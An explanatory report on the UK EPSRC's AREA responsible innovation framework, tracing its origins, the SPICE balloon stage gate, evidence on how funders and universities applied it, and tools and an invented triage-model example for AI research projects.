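# The EPSRC AREA framework and Responsible AI UK: how UK research funders put responsible innovation into practice

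## What the AREA framework asks and where it came from

Responsible innovation means steering research while it is under way, by considering its purposes and possible effects with the people concerned. Many British engineers and computer scientists come across the idea through the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the country's largest public funder of research in those fields. Since October 2013, EPSRC has asked the researchers it funds to do four things about the wider effects of their work: anticipate, reflect, engage and act. The policy is called the AREA framework, after their initials. EPSRC is one of seven research councils within UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a public body formed in 2018 that also includes Innovate UK, which funds business innovation, and Research England, which funds universities.

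The AREA framework came mainly from work on nanotechnology and climate engineering, and it predates two large AI programmes. The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) programme began in 2020 with about £33 million, and a team from Southampton, Nottingham and King's College London coordinated it. Responsible AI UK, led from Southampton, followed in June 2023 with £31 million.

### From a risk register to a policy

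Before EPSRC took up responsible innovation, Britain had been through controversies over "mad cow" disease and genetically modified crops. *Organisational institutionalisation of responsible innovation* (Owen, Pansera and colleagues, 2020) argues that these showed the limits of relying on technical risk assessment and then trying to educate the public. EPSRC's portfolio was also shifting towards synthetic biology, robotics and other fields that could easily cause public controversy.

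In 2009 EPSRC invited proposals on nanoscience for capturing and using carbon dioxide and, as a modest experiment, told applicants for the first time to submit a risk register. The register listed the possible effects of their research on the environment, health and society, with a rough grading of risk and uncertainty. According to EPSRC's (2010) summary of a workshop on the results, peer reviewers read the registers and the funding panel treated them as a secondary criterion. Owen and Goldberg (2010), in *Responsible Innovation*, found that applicants filled them in conservatively. Most of the risks they named were to the health of researchers making and handling nanoparticles. They named few wider environmental effects and no future effects on society.

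That is roughly what one would expect, because a risk register has rows for hazards that somebody can already name and manage, but no obvious place for consequences that nobody can yet foresee. Some applicants addressed this by adding colleagues from other disciplines to look for effects as the research progressed, in a few cases together with the public. The workshop's delegates thought this approach was worth pursuing, but for whole programmes rather than single projects.

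Richard Owen, who ran the pilot, then presented his work to EPSRC's advisory panel on societal issues. A public dialogue on synthetic biology later concluded that research councils should take more responsibility for what they fund, and in 2011 EPSRC's chief executive, David Delpy, publicly committed the council to responsible innovation. That year, Owen, Phil Macnaghten and Jack Stilgoe began the framework project, with funding from EPSRC and its sister council for the social sciences. In *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013), they defined responsible innovation as looking after the future through "collective stewardship of science and innovation in the present". EPSRC published its policy in autumn 2013.

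### Four dimensions and four verbs

The 2013 paper describes four dimensions: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. EPSRC turned each into a verb. The table pairs each dimension with its verb and summarises what EPSRC currently asks under it. The last column applies the framework to an invented case, in which a team trains a model to predict which patients will miss hospital appointments so that clinics can double-book the slots.

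| Dimension | Verb | What EPSRC asks | A question for the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | Anticipate | Describe and analyse possible effects, intended or otherwise, including economic, social and environmental ones. Explore; do not try to predict. | If clinics double-book the patients whom the model flags, who ends up waiting longest? |
| Reflexivity | Reflect | Reflect on the purposes, motives and potential implications of the research, and on its uncertainties, areas of ignorance, assumptions and dilemmas. | Why treat a missed appointment as a fact about the patient and not about the clinic's timetable? |
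| Inclusion | Engage | Open up these visions, effects and questions to broader debate in an inclusive way. | Have people who often miss appointments discussed the tool while the team can still change it? |
| Responsiveness | Act | Use these processes to influence the direction of the research itself. | What did the team alter or drop because of what those people told it? |

The change of wording has had little scrutiny. Owen recalls that EPSRC "felt more comfortable" with the verbs, and he considers their meaning consistent with the original. Murphy, Parry and Walls (2016), in *The EPSRC's Policy of Responsible Innovation from a Trading Zones Perspective*, defend the change as a result of engineers, social scientists and funders needing a shared vocabulary. They have a point, because an engineer can follow four plain instructions without training in social theory, and EPSRC's explanatory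 sentences keep most of the content.

The AREA verbs still lose some of the meaning of the original terms. Reflexivity originally meant a standing habit of questioning the assumptions built into science, whereas a person can reflect once and stop. Inclusion concerns who takes part, and a team can "engage" with an audience it has picked for its friendliness, although EPSRC's text does guard against this by adding "in an inclusive way". The biggest loss is probably in the change from responsiveness to "act". Responsiveness required governance that gave somebody the means to change a project's course when society's concerns called for it, but "act" leaves that job to the researcher.

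### How it differs from ethics review, risk assessment and regulation

AREA asks for more than ethics review, though researchers new to it may well think their university's ethics committee already does this work. *Responsible Research and Innovation* (Owen, Macnaghten and Stilgoe, 2012) explains that conventional ethics review covers the conduct of research on people, animals and genetic material, while risk assessment and regulation deal with unintended harm. All of these concern what society does not want from science. The paper calls for researchers and the public to discuss what they do want from it as well, by asking why the work should be done and who will benefit.

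In the hospital example, an ethics committee would check how the team obtained patients' records, a risk assessment would cover data leaks and wrong predictions, and a regulator would ask whether clinics may lawfully use the tool. The tool could pass all three checks without anyone outside the team having discussed its purpose.

EPSRC's definition follows this line. It describes a process for promoting opportunities that are "socially desirable and undertaken in the public interest", and the process includes risk and regulation but goes beyond them. UKRI, EPSRC's parent body, repeats much of that language in its guidance, *Responsible innovation*, but adds the aim of reducing barriers to the adoption and spread of research. That addition is in tension with the 2012 paper's insistence that responsible innovation must not become a way to speed up goals that policymakers have already set. A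 funder that wants its inventions adopted has a reason to treat public doubts as an obstacle, and serving the public interest conflicts with promoting adoption if the public decides that an invention should not exist.

### The balloon that never flew

The ideas in the framework were tried out on a real project before the framework was finished. In March 2010 EPSRC and its partners held a climate engineering "sandpit", an intensive event at which researchers who have often never met form teams and compete for money. One of the winning projects was SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), led by Matt Watson of the University of Bristol. Its members wanted to know whether particles high in the atmosphere could reflect enough sunlight to cool the Earth.

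Most of SPICE was desk and laboratory work, but the team also planned an outdoor test to learn how a balloon and its tether behave. The balloon would hold up a one-kilometre hose, a one-twentieth scale model of a delivery system, and pumps would push about two bathfuls of water through it. The test could not have affected the climate, but it would have been the UK's first field trial of a technology that might one day reduce the sunlight reaching Earth.

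One sandpit participant told Murphy and colleagues that the group had talked about ethics at the start, but that the subject then "kind of got lost" until the funders "realised what they'd funded". Murphy and colleagues took no part in SPICE, unlike, by their account, everyone who had written critically about the case before them. An EPSRC grant did pay for some of their research, though.

EPSRC's remedy was a stage gate, a decision point at which a project must meet stated conditions before its next phase may start. Owen developed the criteria and Macnaghten chaired the panel. Both helped write the framework, and they drew on this first trial of it for their 2013 paper, which sets out five criteria. Two are conventional, requiring the team to show that it had identified the risks of the test and could manage them, and that the test complied with regulations. The other three came from the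 new thinking. The team had to communicate the project's nature and purpose clearly, describe its possible applications and effects with some means of reviewing them, and find ways to understand the views of the public and stakeholders.

The panel met on 15 June 2011. Its members were two sociologists, an atmospheric scientist, an aerospace engineer and Duncan McLaren, an environmental campaigner. They judged that the team had met the two conventional criteria, asked for more work on the other three, and gave a verdict of "pass pending". One member told Murphy and colleagues that this softer label was tempting because the panel had agreed that failure on one criterion would mean failure of the whole test. The same member said the scientists seemed to think that they had passed and only had some paperwork left to do. Another member was uneasy because he had expected to review a climate technology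 but was reviewing a balloon.

On 14 September the universities and one of the funding councils announced that the test would probably take place within months, and they cited the stage gate as evidence of responsible conduct. On 26 September a coalition of campaign groups published a letter of protest. Three days later came the news of a delay. In a post on his blog, The Reluctant Geoengineer's *Testbed delay* (2011), Watson wrote that the stage-gate panel had recommended the delay and that the SPICE scientists and engineers supported it. The panel never met again. In May 2012 the team cancelled the test, and Banks (2012), in *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled*, reported that SPICE would confine itself to laboratory experiments and simulations. (Murphy and colleagues date the cancellation to October 2012, which cannot be right, as Banks's report appeared on 22 May.)

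*Governing science and technology responsibly*, from Macnaghten's university, Durham, says the framework "led to the withdrawal" of the trial. Durham wrote it for the UK's national assessment of research, which gives universities credit for their influence on the world.

The people who made the decision gave a more mixed account in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon* (2012). Watson first cited the lack of any international agreement on such research. His second reason was a patent application on the delivery technology, made before the project began. Most of the team learned its details only a year into the work. Scientific American's *Canceled* names the applicants as Hugh Hunt, a SPICE investigator, and Peter Davidson, an adviser at the original sandpit. Watson added that discussing these issues properly would take time, and that the test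 became less useful with every month of the project that passed. Hunt instead emphasised that EPSRC had still not given the go-ahead and that the team had "had enough of waiting".

Without the stage gate, EPSRC would have had no ready grounds for withholding money from a test that was safe and, as far as the panel could see, within the rules. But the panel had asked for more work in June, the team announced a launch in September anyway, and the delay came only after the protest. It seems that the gate allowed EPSRC to delay the test, and that pressure from campaigners was a large part of why it did. The patent, which helped turn the delay into a cancellation, was a matter for ordinary conflict-of-interest rules, which UK funders already had. The framework added the demand that engineers testing a hose answer for what the hose might lead to, in a review that Watson found exhausting but fair.

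### What EPSRC expects, and of whom

EPSRC's general policy of 2013 contains no gate for contentious projects, although EPSRC might have concluded from SPICE that they need one. EPSRC "does not wish to be prescriptive" about how researchers build responsible innovation into their work and, as Owen and colleagues note, it left the "how" to universities and researchers. It accepts that detailed consideration may sometimes be "premature or even unwarranted" but may be required in other areas. It recommends that all researchers show awareness of the principles and commitment to them. The policy's expectations fall on three parties.

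- **Researchers** should work ethically and legally, and reflect on their own motives. They should anticipate, reflect and engage on the wider effects and value of their work, in dialogue with the public where appropriate, and tell EPSRC and their university about any concerns, dilemmas or opportunities that emerge.
- **Universities** and other research organisations should respect the principles, accept their own part in promoting them, and help researchers develop the approach as a core capability, with partners from other disciplines and from outside.
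- **EPSRC** undertakes to promote understanding and training, and to welcome requests for money for such work within ordinary grant proposals. It promises to watch for social, environmental, ethical and regulatory problems in new fields and to alert government and regulators to them early. It also says that responsible innovation will be prominent in its strategy and funding plans, including the assessment of proposals.

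EPSRC writes "anticipate, reflect and engage" under the researchers' heading but leaves out "act". The closest item is the duty to inform. A researcher who foresees a harm, discusses it widely, reports it and then carries on as planned has arguably met every item on that list, but has hardly met the framework's own definition of "act". The text also sets no penalty for ignoring any of it, so the policy's force depends on what EPSRC writes into each call for proposals.

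EPSRC's policy page, last updated on 20 January 2026, still uses the 2013 definition, and UKRI's guidance from July 2026 still directs researchers to the page.

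## How a funder builds the framework into its grants

EPSRC awards much of its funding through calls for proposals, which set out what applicants must write and what reviewers must judge. A call therefore determines whether a general policy is binding. EPSRC can include the AREA framework in a call in four ways, ranging from a mention that applicants may ignore to a score that can lead to their rejection.

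A funder's lightest option is to include a few lines with a link to the framework. This requires nothing of applicants and leaves them free to decide whether their work raises wider questions. That may be enough for much of EPSRC's portfolio, since research in fields such as number theory raises few questions for a citizens' panel to discuss. But applicants are busy and can ignore the link without penalty.

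If EPSRC asks applicants to consider the framework, they at least have to write a paragraph about it. This takes little work and may start a useful conversation within the team. But applicants may equally copy the paragraph from their last application, and nobody is assigned to check.

A funder can go further and require activities with a plan and a budget, such as a social scientist's salary or a series of meetings with patients. EPSRC's *Research integrity in healthcare technologies* suggests that applicants request money for training, for colleagues from the social sciences, and for the travel and meetings that dialogue requires. Budgeted activities are harder to forget than principles, but they use money that could have paid for research, and they make little sense for work that is decades from any use. A team can also hire one person to be responsible on everybody's behalf, an attitude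 that one of Owen and colleagues' interviewees described as "we'll get a social scientist involved to take care of it".

Scoring is the strongest option because it affects who gets the money. It also provokes the sharpest objection about academic freedom, that reviewers could mark down good physics because they dislike where it might lead. Scoring works only if reviewers can judge the answers, because otherwise it rewards the most fluent writers.

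Unlike the stage gate for the SPICE balloon, none of these options ensures that anyone checks what a team does after it receives the grant.

### What EPSRC wrote into its calls

To find out which options EPSRC had used, Owen and colleagues searched 299 call documents from 2013 to 2017 for mentions of responsible innovation or the AREA framework. They ran the same search on every proposal EPSRC received between April 2009 and February 2017, read reports from its PhD centres, and interviewed 11 EPSRC staff and 13 academics. Of the 299 calls, 58 (19%) mentioned responsible innovation or the framework, and most of those only included a signpost.

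| What EPSRC did in the call | Share of the 58 calls | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed to the framework and asked nothing more | 59% | 34 |
| Asked applicants to consider it or adhere to it | 19% | 11 |
| Asked them to build activities into the proposal | 18% | 10 |
| Tied it to the assessment of proposals | not given | 2 |

(The percentages leave a few calls unclassified, and the two calls tied to assessment may also appear in another row.)

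The share of EPSRC calls that asked applicants to do anything about responsible innovation rose only slightly, from about 7% in 2013–2014 to about 9% in 2015–2017. The share that mentioned it rose from about 7% to about a third, largely because EPSRC staff added a standard paragraph signposting it to the end of their call template in 2015. The early calls that did ask something of applicants were also more demanding than the later ones.

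An EPSRC interviewee explained that the council included responsible innovation in calls on "topics of a sensitive nature" and left it as website guidance for everyone else. This is a defensible way to keep the burden proportionate, but it relies on EPSRC staff being able to predict which topics will be sensitive, and the framework exists partly because funders are bad at such predictions.

Applicants mostly did what EPSRC asked of them and no more. In no year did as many as 1.5% of applications mention responsible innovation. Among standard proposals, for which researchers choose their own topic, the search found eight between 2009 and 2017, and EPSRC funded two of them. Where the council insisted, people complied. Quantum technology, PhD centres and synthetic biology made up 81% by value of the funded projects that mentioned the subject, and EPSRC had required or expected it in the calls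 behind them. (That is the value of whole projects, of which responsible innovation was probably a small part.)

When EPSRC encouraged its PhD centres to teach responsible innovation but did not require it, few reported specific training. These Centres for Doctoral Training are EPSRC-funded programmes that each train a group of PhD students in one field. In its 2013 call for new centres, EPSRC encouraged applicants to include training in responsible innovation but did not make it a criterion for funding. Three years later it asked the 115 centres what they were doing to help students reflect on wider ethical issues, and gave responsible innovation training as an example. About 91% described something related to ethics. Only about four centres (3.5%) reported specific training in line with the AREA framework, and another 13% mentioned responsible innovation vaguely or as a plan. Each centre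 had just 100 words for its answer, so some may have left out training they offered, although the example in the question makes that less likely.

All these figures come from keyword searches, which would count a team that only pasted in the acronym and miss one that spent months talking to patients under the name of "co-design". Owen and colleagues acknowledge that useful practice may go by other names, and they could not tell from their data what the funded projects did. Their 2017 figures cover only part of the year and 12 calls. All 13 academics interviewed had direct experience of responsible innovation, so the interviews reveal little about the many researchers who had none. Two of the four authors had helped to design the framework and might be expected to favour it, so the poor results they report are, if anything, more credible. But their advice that research councils should be more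 assertive about responsible innovation deserves more caution.

### Why daily work went on as before

Part of Owen and colleagues' explanation is decoupling, a term from organisational theory for adopting a policy on paper while daily work goes on as before. This can happen without bad faith. Universities face many demands at once, and when a new one arrives without an old one going away, people tend to meet it with as little effort as they can.

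This is usually sensible for an academic. Universities judge their staff largely on what counts in the national research assessment, which did not include responsible innovation at the time of the study. Interviewees thought that spending time on it could set back a junior researcher's career. Peer reviewers concentrated on technical excellence, and nobody seriously questioned applicants' claims about the benefits of their work. One interviewee thought researchers made such claims "only to get funding".

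Government policy had a similar effect. Ministers wanted research to raise growth and productivity, and they committed large sums to that aim. Many interviewees expected resistance to responsible innovation wherever it seemed to conflict with growth.

Some of the decoupling was relabelling, with researchers treating research integrity, laboratory safety or a talk at a school as responsible innovation. One interviewee had found researchers confident about engaging the public but had seen no sign of the framework's other three dimensions. Where the idea did take hold, it often depended on one senior enthusiast. An interviewee said that at one organisation it "literally fell apart" when that person left.

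### Failure, slow change or ethics-washing

Owen and colleagues say their results could mean that the policy failed. A less harsh reading they offer is that universities were still working out what responsible innovation means for them, and that experiments, arguments and even decoupling are part of such a change. They point out that earlier research council initiatives, such as the drive to make academics attend to the impact of their work, took about a decade and involved money, formal expectations and sanctions.

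A harsher critic would call the policy ethics-washing, which means using the language or procedures of ethics to look responsible without acting differently. This charge goes beyond decoupling because it implies that somebody gains from the appearance. The SPICE case partly supports the charge because the project's backers advertised the stage gate before the team had fully passed it. But EPSRC did more than it needed to if it only wanted to look good. It opened its internal records to Owen and colleagues, received their unflattering report in April 2018, and tightened its rules for PhD centres the same year.

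In *Responsible innovation: its institutionalisation and a critique*, Genus and Iskandarova (2018) analysed the language of a founding text in the field and reviewed how responsible innovation had spread. They concluded that a dominant set of perspectives, practices and actors stands in the way of a truly responsive and inclusive approach. If they are right, better compliance by universities would not be enough, because the problem starts with who gets to define responsible innovation. EPSRC's version did come from a small circle of academics and council staff.

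The slow-change reading is hard to refute because even decoupling counts as a stage on the way. Testing it would require a deadline and a measure. If the drive for impact is a fair comparison, the change should have been visible by about 2023. The measure would have to be the decisions that project teams make. Someone would have to pick a sample of projects before knowing how they turn out, and record what each team planned, whom it talked to, and what it then changed or dropped. If such changes became more common, and continued after the local enthusiast had left, the shift would be slow but real. If people mentioned the framework more often but the projects stayed the same, the policy would have failed, and if funders and universities had advertised those mentions in the meantime, the charge of ethics-washing would be fair.

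### Compulsory training for PhD students

In 2018 EPSRC launched a second large call for doctoral centres. It required training in line with the AREA framework for every PhD student, with more training in certain priority areas, and made applicants show that they had committed resources. It funded 75 centres in early 2019. Five years earlier, EPSRC had only encouraged centres of the same kind to provide this training, so the two calls together are the nearest thing to an experiment in the framework's history.

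In an EPSRC-funded study, *Built in, not bolted on*, Ten Holter, Stahl and Jirotka (2022) examined the new centres through their directors during the first year. They found that responsible innovation was becoming established very unevenly and concluded that it would need greater organisational change, although a first year is early to judge.

BrisSynBio, a synthetic biology centre at the University of Bristol, had more time, and its funding agreement required it to put responsible innovation into practice. *Embedding Responsible Innovation within Synthetic Biology research and innovation* (Pansera, Owen and colleagues, 2020) follows the centre from 2014 to 2019. Its staff went well beyond public engagement and tried some inventive things, but the centre struggled to establish whether any of this changed how its scientists routinely worked. Owen works at the same university, so the paper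 is unlikely to be biased against the centre.

The centres' own descriptions do not show whether they have redirected their research. Swansea University, for example, tells PhD supervisors at its computing centre that responsible innovation is "a thread that runs throughout all our work", but a centre's staff could write that either way.

A more direct test came from Cranfield University, funded by the British Academy and the Leverhulme Trust, not EPSRC. In *The EPSRC's responsible innovation framework*, Rose, Shortland and colleagues (2023) noted that little research had examined whether training changes what researchers design. They interviewed and surveyed EPSRC-funded researchers and PhD students about this question. The survey received 138 responses in autumn 2022, of which 103 came from PhD students and more than half came from five institutions. The team recruited partly on social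 media and partly through the people who run doctoral programmes, so it probably reached students who had received the training, or who cared about it, more easily than others. The other 35 responses are too few to represent the established researchers who write most proposals. The survey also relied on people's reports of their own work, which are weaker evidence than the work itself. Rose and colleagues call the project a pilot.

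Brahic, Miao and colleagues studied 49 science and engineering postgraduates at six UK universities in *Reflexive, relevant and interactive* (2024). Most had no formal training in responsible innovation, and they were generally unaware of the frameworks. This does not show that EPSRC's requirement failed, because the researchers wanted to know what students think before any training, added a few trained students only for comparison, and included master's students, whom the requirement does not cover. The students could still give examples of responsible research from their own countries and cultures, which is a reason to take the worry about keyword searches seriously.

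### What applicants face now

All standard proposals must now address responsible innovation, a subject that Owen and colleagues found mentioned eight times among such proposals. Loughborough University's *Transition to the Funding Service* lists "Ethics and responsible research and innovation" as one of five core sections in UKRI's application form for these grants. In an EPSRC call for research networks, last updated in October 2025, UKRI gives applicants up to 500 words to set out the issues that their work raises, or to explain why it raises none. At least three reviewers assess each application. If it wins enough support, a panel scores it against criteria that include ethics and responsible research and innovation. The University of Reading's *Ethics and Responsible Research* warns staff that UKRI will score their approach.

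EPSRC has formally moved from the weakest option to the strongest for its ordinary grants, but reviewers score something much narrower than AREA. UKRI tells them to check that applicants have identified and evaluated the relevant "ethical or responsible research and innovation considerations" and explained how they will manage them, which is close to the risk register of 2009. Applicants must also cover conventional research ethics in the same 500 words, and the section's additional questions concern animals, human participants and tissue samples. An applicant could probably do well by describing consent forms and data security, without asking why the work should be done or talking to anybody outside the team. Because every applicant now has to fill in a section with responsible innovation in its title, a keyword search would no longer be informative.

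The question is short because applicants had complained, as UKRI's *Improving the funding service* reports, that under the old system the councils kept adding requests for information and never removed any. Generative AI makes the question even easier to answer, but it also makes the answers less informative. Anyone can now produce 500 plausible words on responsible innovation in about a minute, so reviewers learn little about the team from reading them. UKRI acknowledges that such tools are transforming how people write applications, and is changing how it assesses grants from October 2026, partly to reach decisions faster.

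EPSRC has been less prescriptive with its Impact Acceleration Accounts, which universities spend on getting research into use. Its guidance for these accounts suggested ways to support responsible innovation, including making it part of how universities assess projects, but stressed that there was "no formal requirement" to adopt them. It also warned against turning responsible innovation into a tick-box exercise. The University of Glasgow's *Responsible Research and Innovation in IAA Projects* tells applicants to say specifically what they will do in their own project rather than just cite existing policies, which is a sensible precaution against policy becoming decoupled from practice.

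Two other measures address the causes that Owen and colleagues identified. UKRI lets holders of some EPSRC fellowships spend 20% to 50% of their time on a "plus" component, which can be responsible innovation, so the work counts towards a career for a few people. Many EPSRC staff also took a course in 2023 and 2024 on helping applicants with responsible innovation, according to Catalyst Editorial's *Reflections on responsible research and innovation (RRI) and RRI training*, an account by the course's providers.

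### Grants for artificial intelligence

Responsible AI UK grew out of UKRI's call *Responsible and trustworthy artificial intelligence*, which closed in February 2023 and offered a single award of up to £25 million. UKRI required the winner to embed the principles of responsible innovation throughout its activities. Under one of the two primary criteria, the panel had to judge whether applicants had requested appropriate resources for "community building, responsible innovation or public engagement". Because of the "or", a bid with a good budget for networking events could arguably satisfy this test. UKRI required at least one costed staff post for equality, diversity and inclusion, but set no such condition for responsible innovation.

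In the same call, UKRI distinguished responsible AI, the programme's subject, from responsible research and innovation, which it described as aimed at "checks and controls that are applied to research in any discipline". That description hardly matches EPSRC's own policy. Applicants also had to show how they would help to increase public "understanding, trust and acceptance" of AI. A team that found the public had good reason to reject a system would have served responsible innovation well but missed the target of increasing acceptance.

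UKRI also funds PhD centres on responsible AI. One, on responsible and trustworthy language technology, admitted its first cohort in 2024, according to the presentation *Designing Responsible Natural Language Processing*. *Developing AI skills in the UKRI-supported community* (Stanfield, Nelles and Vorley, 2026) identified gaps in the responsible and ethical use of AI among the wider community of researchers UKRI supports.

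UKRI's first AI strategy dates from February 2026, according to OECD's *UKRI AI Strategy* (2026). It directs more than £1.6 billion to the AI sector and promises the AI projects UKRI funds tools and training for responsible development, "mandated where appropriate". The strategy does not specify where a mandate would be appropriate or mention the AREA framework, though it promises a delivery plan. Its vision begins with economic growth, which University of Cambridge's *UKRI overhauls funding model* reports is also a central aim of UKRI's new funding model for 2026 to 2030. The pressure that Owen and colleagues' interviewees described therefore remains.

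## How an AI research project applies the framework

EPSRC leaves the method to researchers, so a team following the framework has to turn "anticipate, reflect, engage and act" into specific tasks, each with a person responsible and a deadline. In practice this takes five steps, because someone must first plan and fund the work. The table gives the choice a team faces at each step, what it should record, and a sign that it treated the step as a formality.

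| Step | Choice | Written result | Sign that the team did it only for form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan and cost | Who does the work, when, and with what money | Budget lines, and dates that fall before the main design decisions | Every activity comes after the team has settled the design |
| Anticipate effects | Which harms and benefits to look for, and for whom | A list of effects, who would bear each one, and how the team would notice it | The list contains only benefits, or only risks that the team has already dealt with |
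| Examine purposes and assumptions (reflect) | Whether this is the right problem, and what would count as success | The project's assumptions, with a way to test each | No assumption on the list could turn out to be false |
| Involve those affected (engage) | Who takes part, and what they may decide | What people asked for and how the team answered | The record has attendance figures but no disagreements |
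| Record decisions (act) | Whether to change the project, stop it or carry on | A dated log of decisions, with reasons | The log lists meetings but no decisions |

A team can do all this properly and still carry on as planned, as long as it can explain why. But ORBIT's *The EPSRC AREA framework, explained for researchers* warns that without "act" the other three verbs become "an audit trail rather than a working method". (ORBIT is a training service that grew out of an EPSRC-funded project.)

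Researchers also need to repeat the steps. Leonard and Tochia's *From Episteme to Techne* describes their TAS Hub study of cleaners' attitudes to robots. They criticise many projects for putting responsible innovation in a separate work package, where it doesn't affect the rest of the project. They prefer to return to all four steps (anticipate, reflect, engage and act) throughout the research.

### The grid, the questionnaire and the cards

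The word "reflect" alone gives a computer scientist little guidance. Between 2011 and 2013, researchers at Oxford and De Montfort universities interviewed people in British computing about their professional responsibilities. *Responsible Research and Innovation in the Digital Age* (Jirotka, Grimpe and colleagues, 2017) groups the interviewees' worries under four headings. They worried that nobody can predict how people will use software (product), and that it can spread widely on the day of its release with little oversight (process). They also worried that so many people contribute to software that nobody is clearly responsible for the result (people), and that as systems merge, it becomes harder to say what each one is for (purpose).

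The AREA-4P grid combines these four Ps with the four verbs to give 16 cells, each with its own questions. In ORBIT's *RRI Foundation Course Participant handbook*, one question in the "reflect" and "people" cell is who will take responsibility if things go wrong.

The handbook also has a method for scoring, from 1 to 5, how much of this work a project needs. The score depends on the technology's readiness for use, how many UN Sustainable Development Goals it affects, and whether those effects are quantified. A technology with unquantified effects on two or more goals always gets a 5. If the team quantifies the effects, the same technology at an early stage can drop to a 2. This lets a team cut its workload by producing numbers, whether good or bad, although unknown effects do deserve more attention.

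ORBIT's *Self Assessment Tool* is a questionnaire in which researchers rate statements such as "We explicitly consider all positive & negative consequences of our research" on five levels from "Unaware" to "Strategic". They then get a radar graph of their strengths and weaknesses. The top level means that the researcher's organisation requires the practice for all projects, so a researcher at a university with a strict policy could get the top rating without having considered the consequences of their own research. The graph in ORBIT's handbook has axes for anticipation, reflection and engagement, but none for action.

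Urquhart and Craigon's *The Moral-IT Deck* (2021) presents physical cards and a board that design teams use to discuss the ethical risks of a system and plan safeguards. Craigon has since combined the deck with design fiction, inventing a future technology for sharing data in the food system and then using the cards to look for its harms.

Card tools of this kind can take two hours or more, so the TAS Hub and Nottingham's Horizon institute made a quicker deck, the Prompts and Practice Cards. *Responsible Research and Innovation (RRI) Prompts and Practice Cards* (Portillo, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2023) describes a first version of 18 cards that a group could complete in 20 to 30 minutes. The current version has one card for each of the 16 cells, with questions on the top half and possible actions on the bottom. According to Cardographer, the website that hosts the deck, one exercise takes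 about an hour and produces a first action plan. Extra cards list people a team might forget, such as "a tech-savvy criminal" and someone who will be alive in 20 years' time.

Portillo (2024), in *Responsible Innovation Prompt and Practice Cards*, counts more than 300 printed decks and over 50 workshops and other events, and says that all 61 people who had answered a survey received the cards well. Many winners of Responsible AI UK grants told the makers that they had used the deck to prepare their bids. This is evidence that people like the cards and that the cards help with proposals, but not that they change research. Portillo and colleagues write that using their cards, or any other tool, does not mean that responsible innovation "can be considered 'done'".

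### An invented example: ranking emergency patients

Suppose a university team is building a model that ranks emergency department patients by urgency, using the notes and vital signs nurses record when patients arrive. The case and all its numbers are fictional.

In its proposal, the team budgets for a shadow trial, in which the model ranks real patients but staff do not see the ranking. It also budgets for a quarter of a colleague's time to run the responsible innovation work, interpreters' fees, and payments to patients for attending meetings. It leaves four months free after the trial. None of the framework's four verbs covers budgeting, but "act" depends on it, because a team with no spare months will usually find a reason to carry on as planned.

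**Anticipate.** While working through the cards, the team discusses who could be left out. Someone points out that the notes may be less detailed for patients who cannot describe their symptoms in English. The team decides to record who needs an interpreter and to count the model's errors for those patients separately. It asks the hospital for this information now because nobody could detect the problem later without it.

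In the **Reflect** step, the team finds it had assumed that a short note means a minor complaint, when it may only mean that the nurse had no interpreter. It had also assumed that one overall error rate would show whether the model was safe. It decides to judge the model by its error rate in each group of patients.

**Engage.** Before the trial, the team brings together nurses, doctors and patients, including some patients who have needed an interpreter, to decide how many urgent cases the model may miss. A more sensitive model would miss fewer but raise more false alarms, each of which could move somebody ahead of a sicker patient. The right balance depends on the setting. In *Responsibility and Regulation* (McGarry, Crabtree and colleagues, 2024), a data scientist at a medical device company explained that with a slow disease and yearly check-ups, a missed case may do less harm than a needless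 referral. In an emergency department, a missed case can be fatal. The participants agree to limit missed urgent cases to 5% in every patient group, and to stop the trial if the model exceeds that limit in any of them.

**Act.** Doctors later confirm that 1,000 of the patients in the trial were urgent. The model missed 40 of them (4%), so it would have passed if the team had checked only the overall rate. But it missed 15 of the 150 who needed an interpreter (10%), compared with 25 of the other 850 (2.9%). The limit allows seven misses in a group of 150. Chance is unlikely to explain the excess, since the 95% confidence interval for the 10% rate, about 6% to 16%, is entirely above the limit. The team stops the trial and logs the date, the figures and the reason. This is a stage gate like the one for the SPICE balloon, but the team agreed a numerical limit beforehand, which leaves less room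 for a "pass pending".

The nurses may do worse than the model. If they miss 12% of the same patients without it, stopping the trial at a fixed limit leaves those patients with the worse system, so the team has good reason to count the nurses' misses during the trial too. If the nurses do worse, the team should take that result to the people who set the limit and let them reconsider it. Relaxing the limit without consulting them would make the earlier meeting pointless. The team could also get under 5% by excluding everyone who needs an interpreter, but that would improve the figures without helping those patients.

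### Two twelve-month projects

*Implementing Responsible Innovation* (Stahl, Portillo and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to help two projects do this kind of work. The projects belonged to two linked programmes, one on trustworthy autonomous systems and the other on the ethical use of personal data. Between July and September 2021, the researchers also interviewed 14 people from the programmes, most of whom worked on 12-month projects.

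The researchers say that they were "not detached objective observers". One of the programmes funded them, and they wanted it to take responsible innovation more seriously. They chose the ORBIT questionnaire and the Moral-IT cards because they knew them well. Stahl had published the questionnaire, and his co-author Craigon had helped make the cards. Outside help should have had a good chance of working here, because both project teams had volunteered and both programmes already required applicants for internal funding to complete a section on responsible innovation.

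One team was developing a way to capture what consumers want from everyday products. It found the cards and questionnaire very time-consuming but later thought the time was well spent, partly because the exercise helped with its ethics application. The other team was working with a company that offers online counselling to train a language model to spot bullying, self-harm and other dangers in online forum posts. When the researchers asked how the team would handle parental consent for children under 13, the team and its partners dropped those children's data from the project.

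That is a simple example of the framework's "act" step, and it solved the consent problem. It also means the model was not trained on the youngest children's posts, which would matter if the company ever used it on them.

Even so, Stahl and colleagues concluded that their work "had little immediate impact" on the research. They had meant to write an action plan with each team. But organising everything took longer than they expected, neither team had set time aside for it, and one card workshop took place only halfway through the project. Their advice was mostly useful for the teams' next projects.

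The interviews help explain why. All 14 people said that doing research responsibly was very important to them, but many had trouble finding the time. One said that everybody accepts that researchers need time for ethics forms, but that work which is not mandatory is "not part of your job in a way". An interviewee from a partner organisation said that academic and commercial timetables clashed, and that it was hard to start again after disappointing findings. Others did not know what funders or universities expected of them. One had written a section on the AREA framework with only web pages for help and "had to guess what it was".

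Some of these complaints are surprising because the programmes required every bid to include a responsible innovation plan. The programmes probably did not protect the time needed to carry out those plans. This is a mild case of decoupling among people who believed in the policy.

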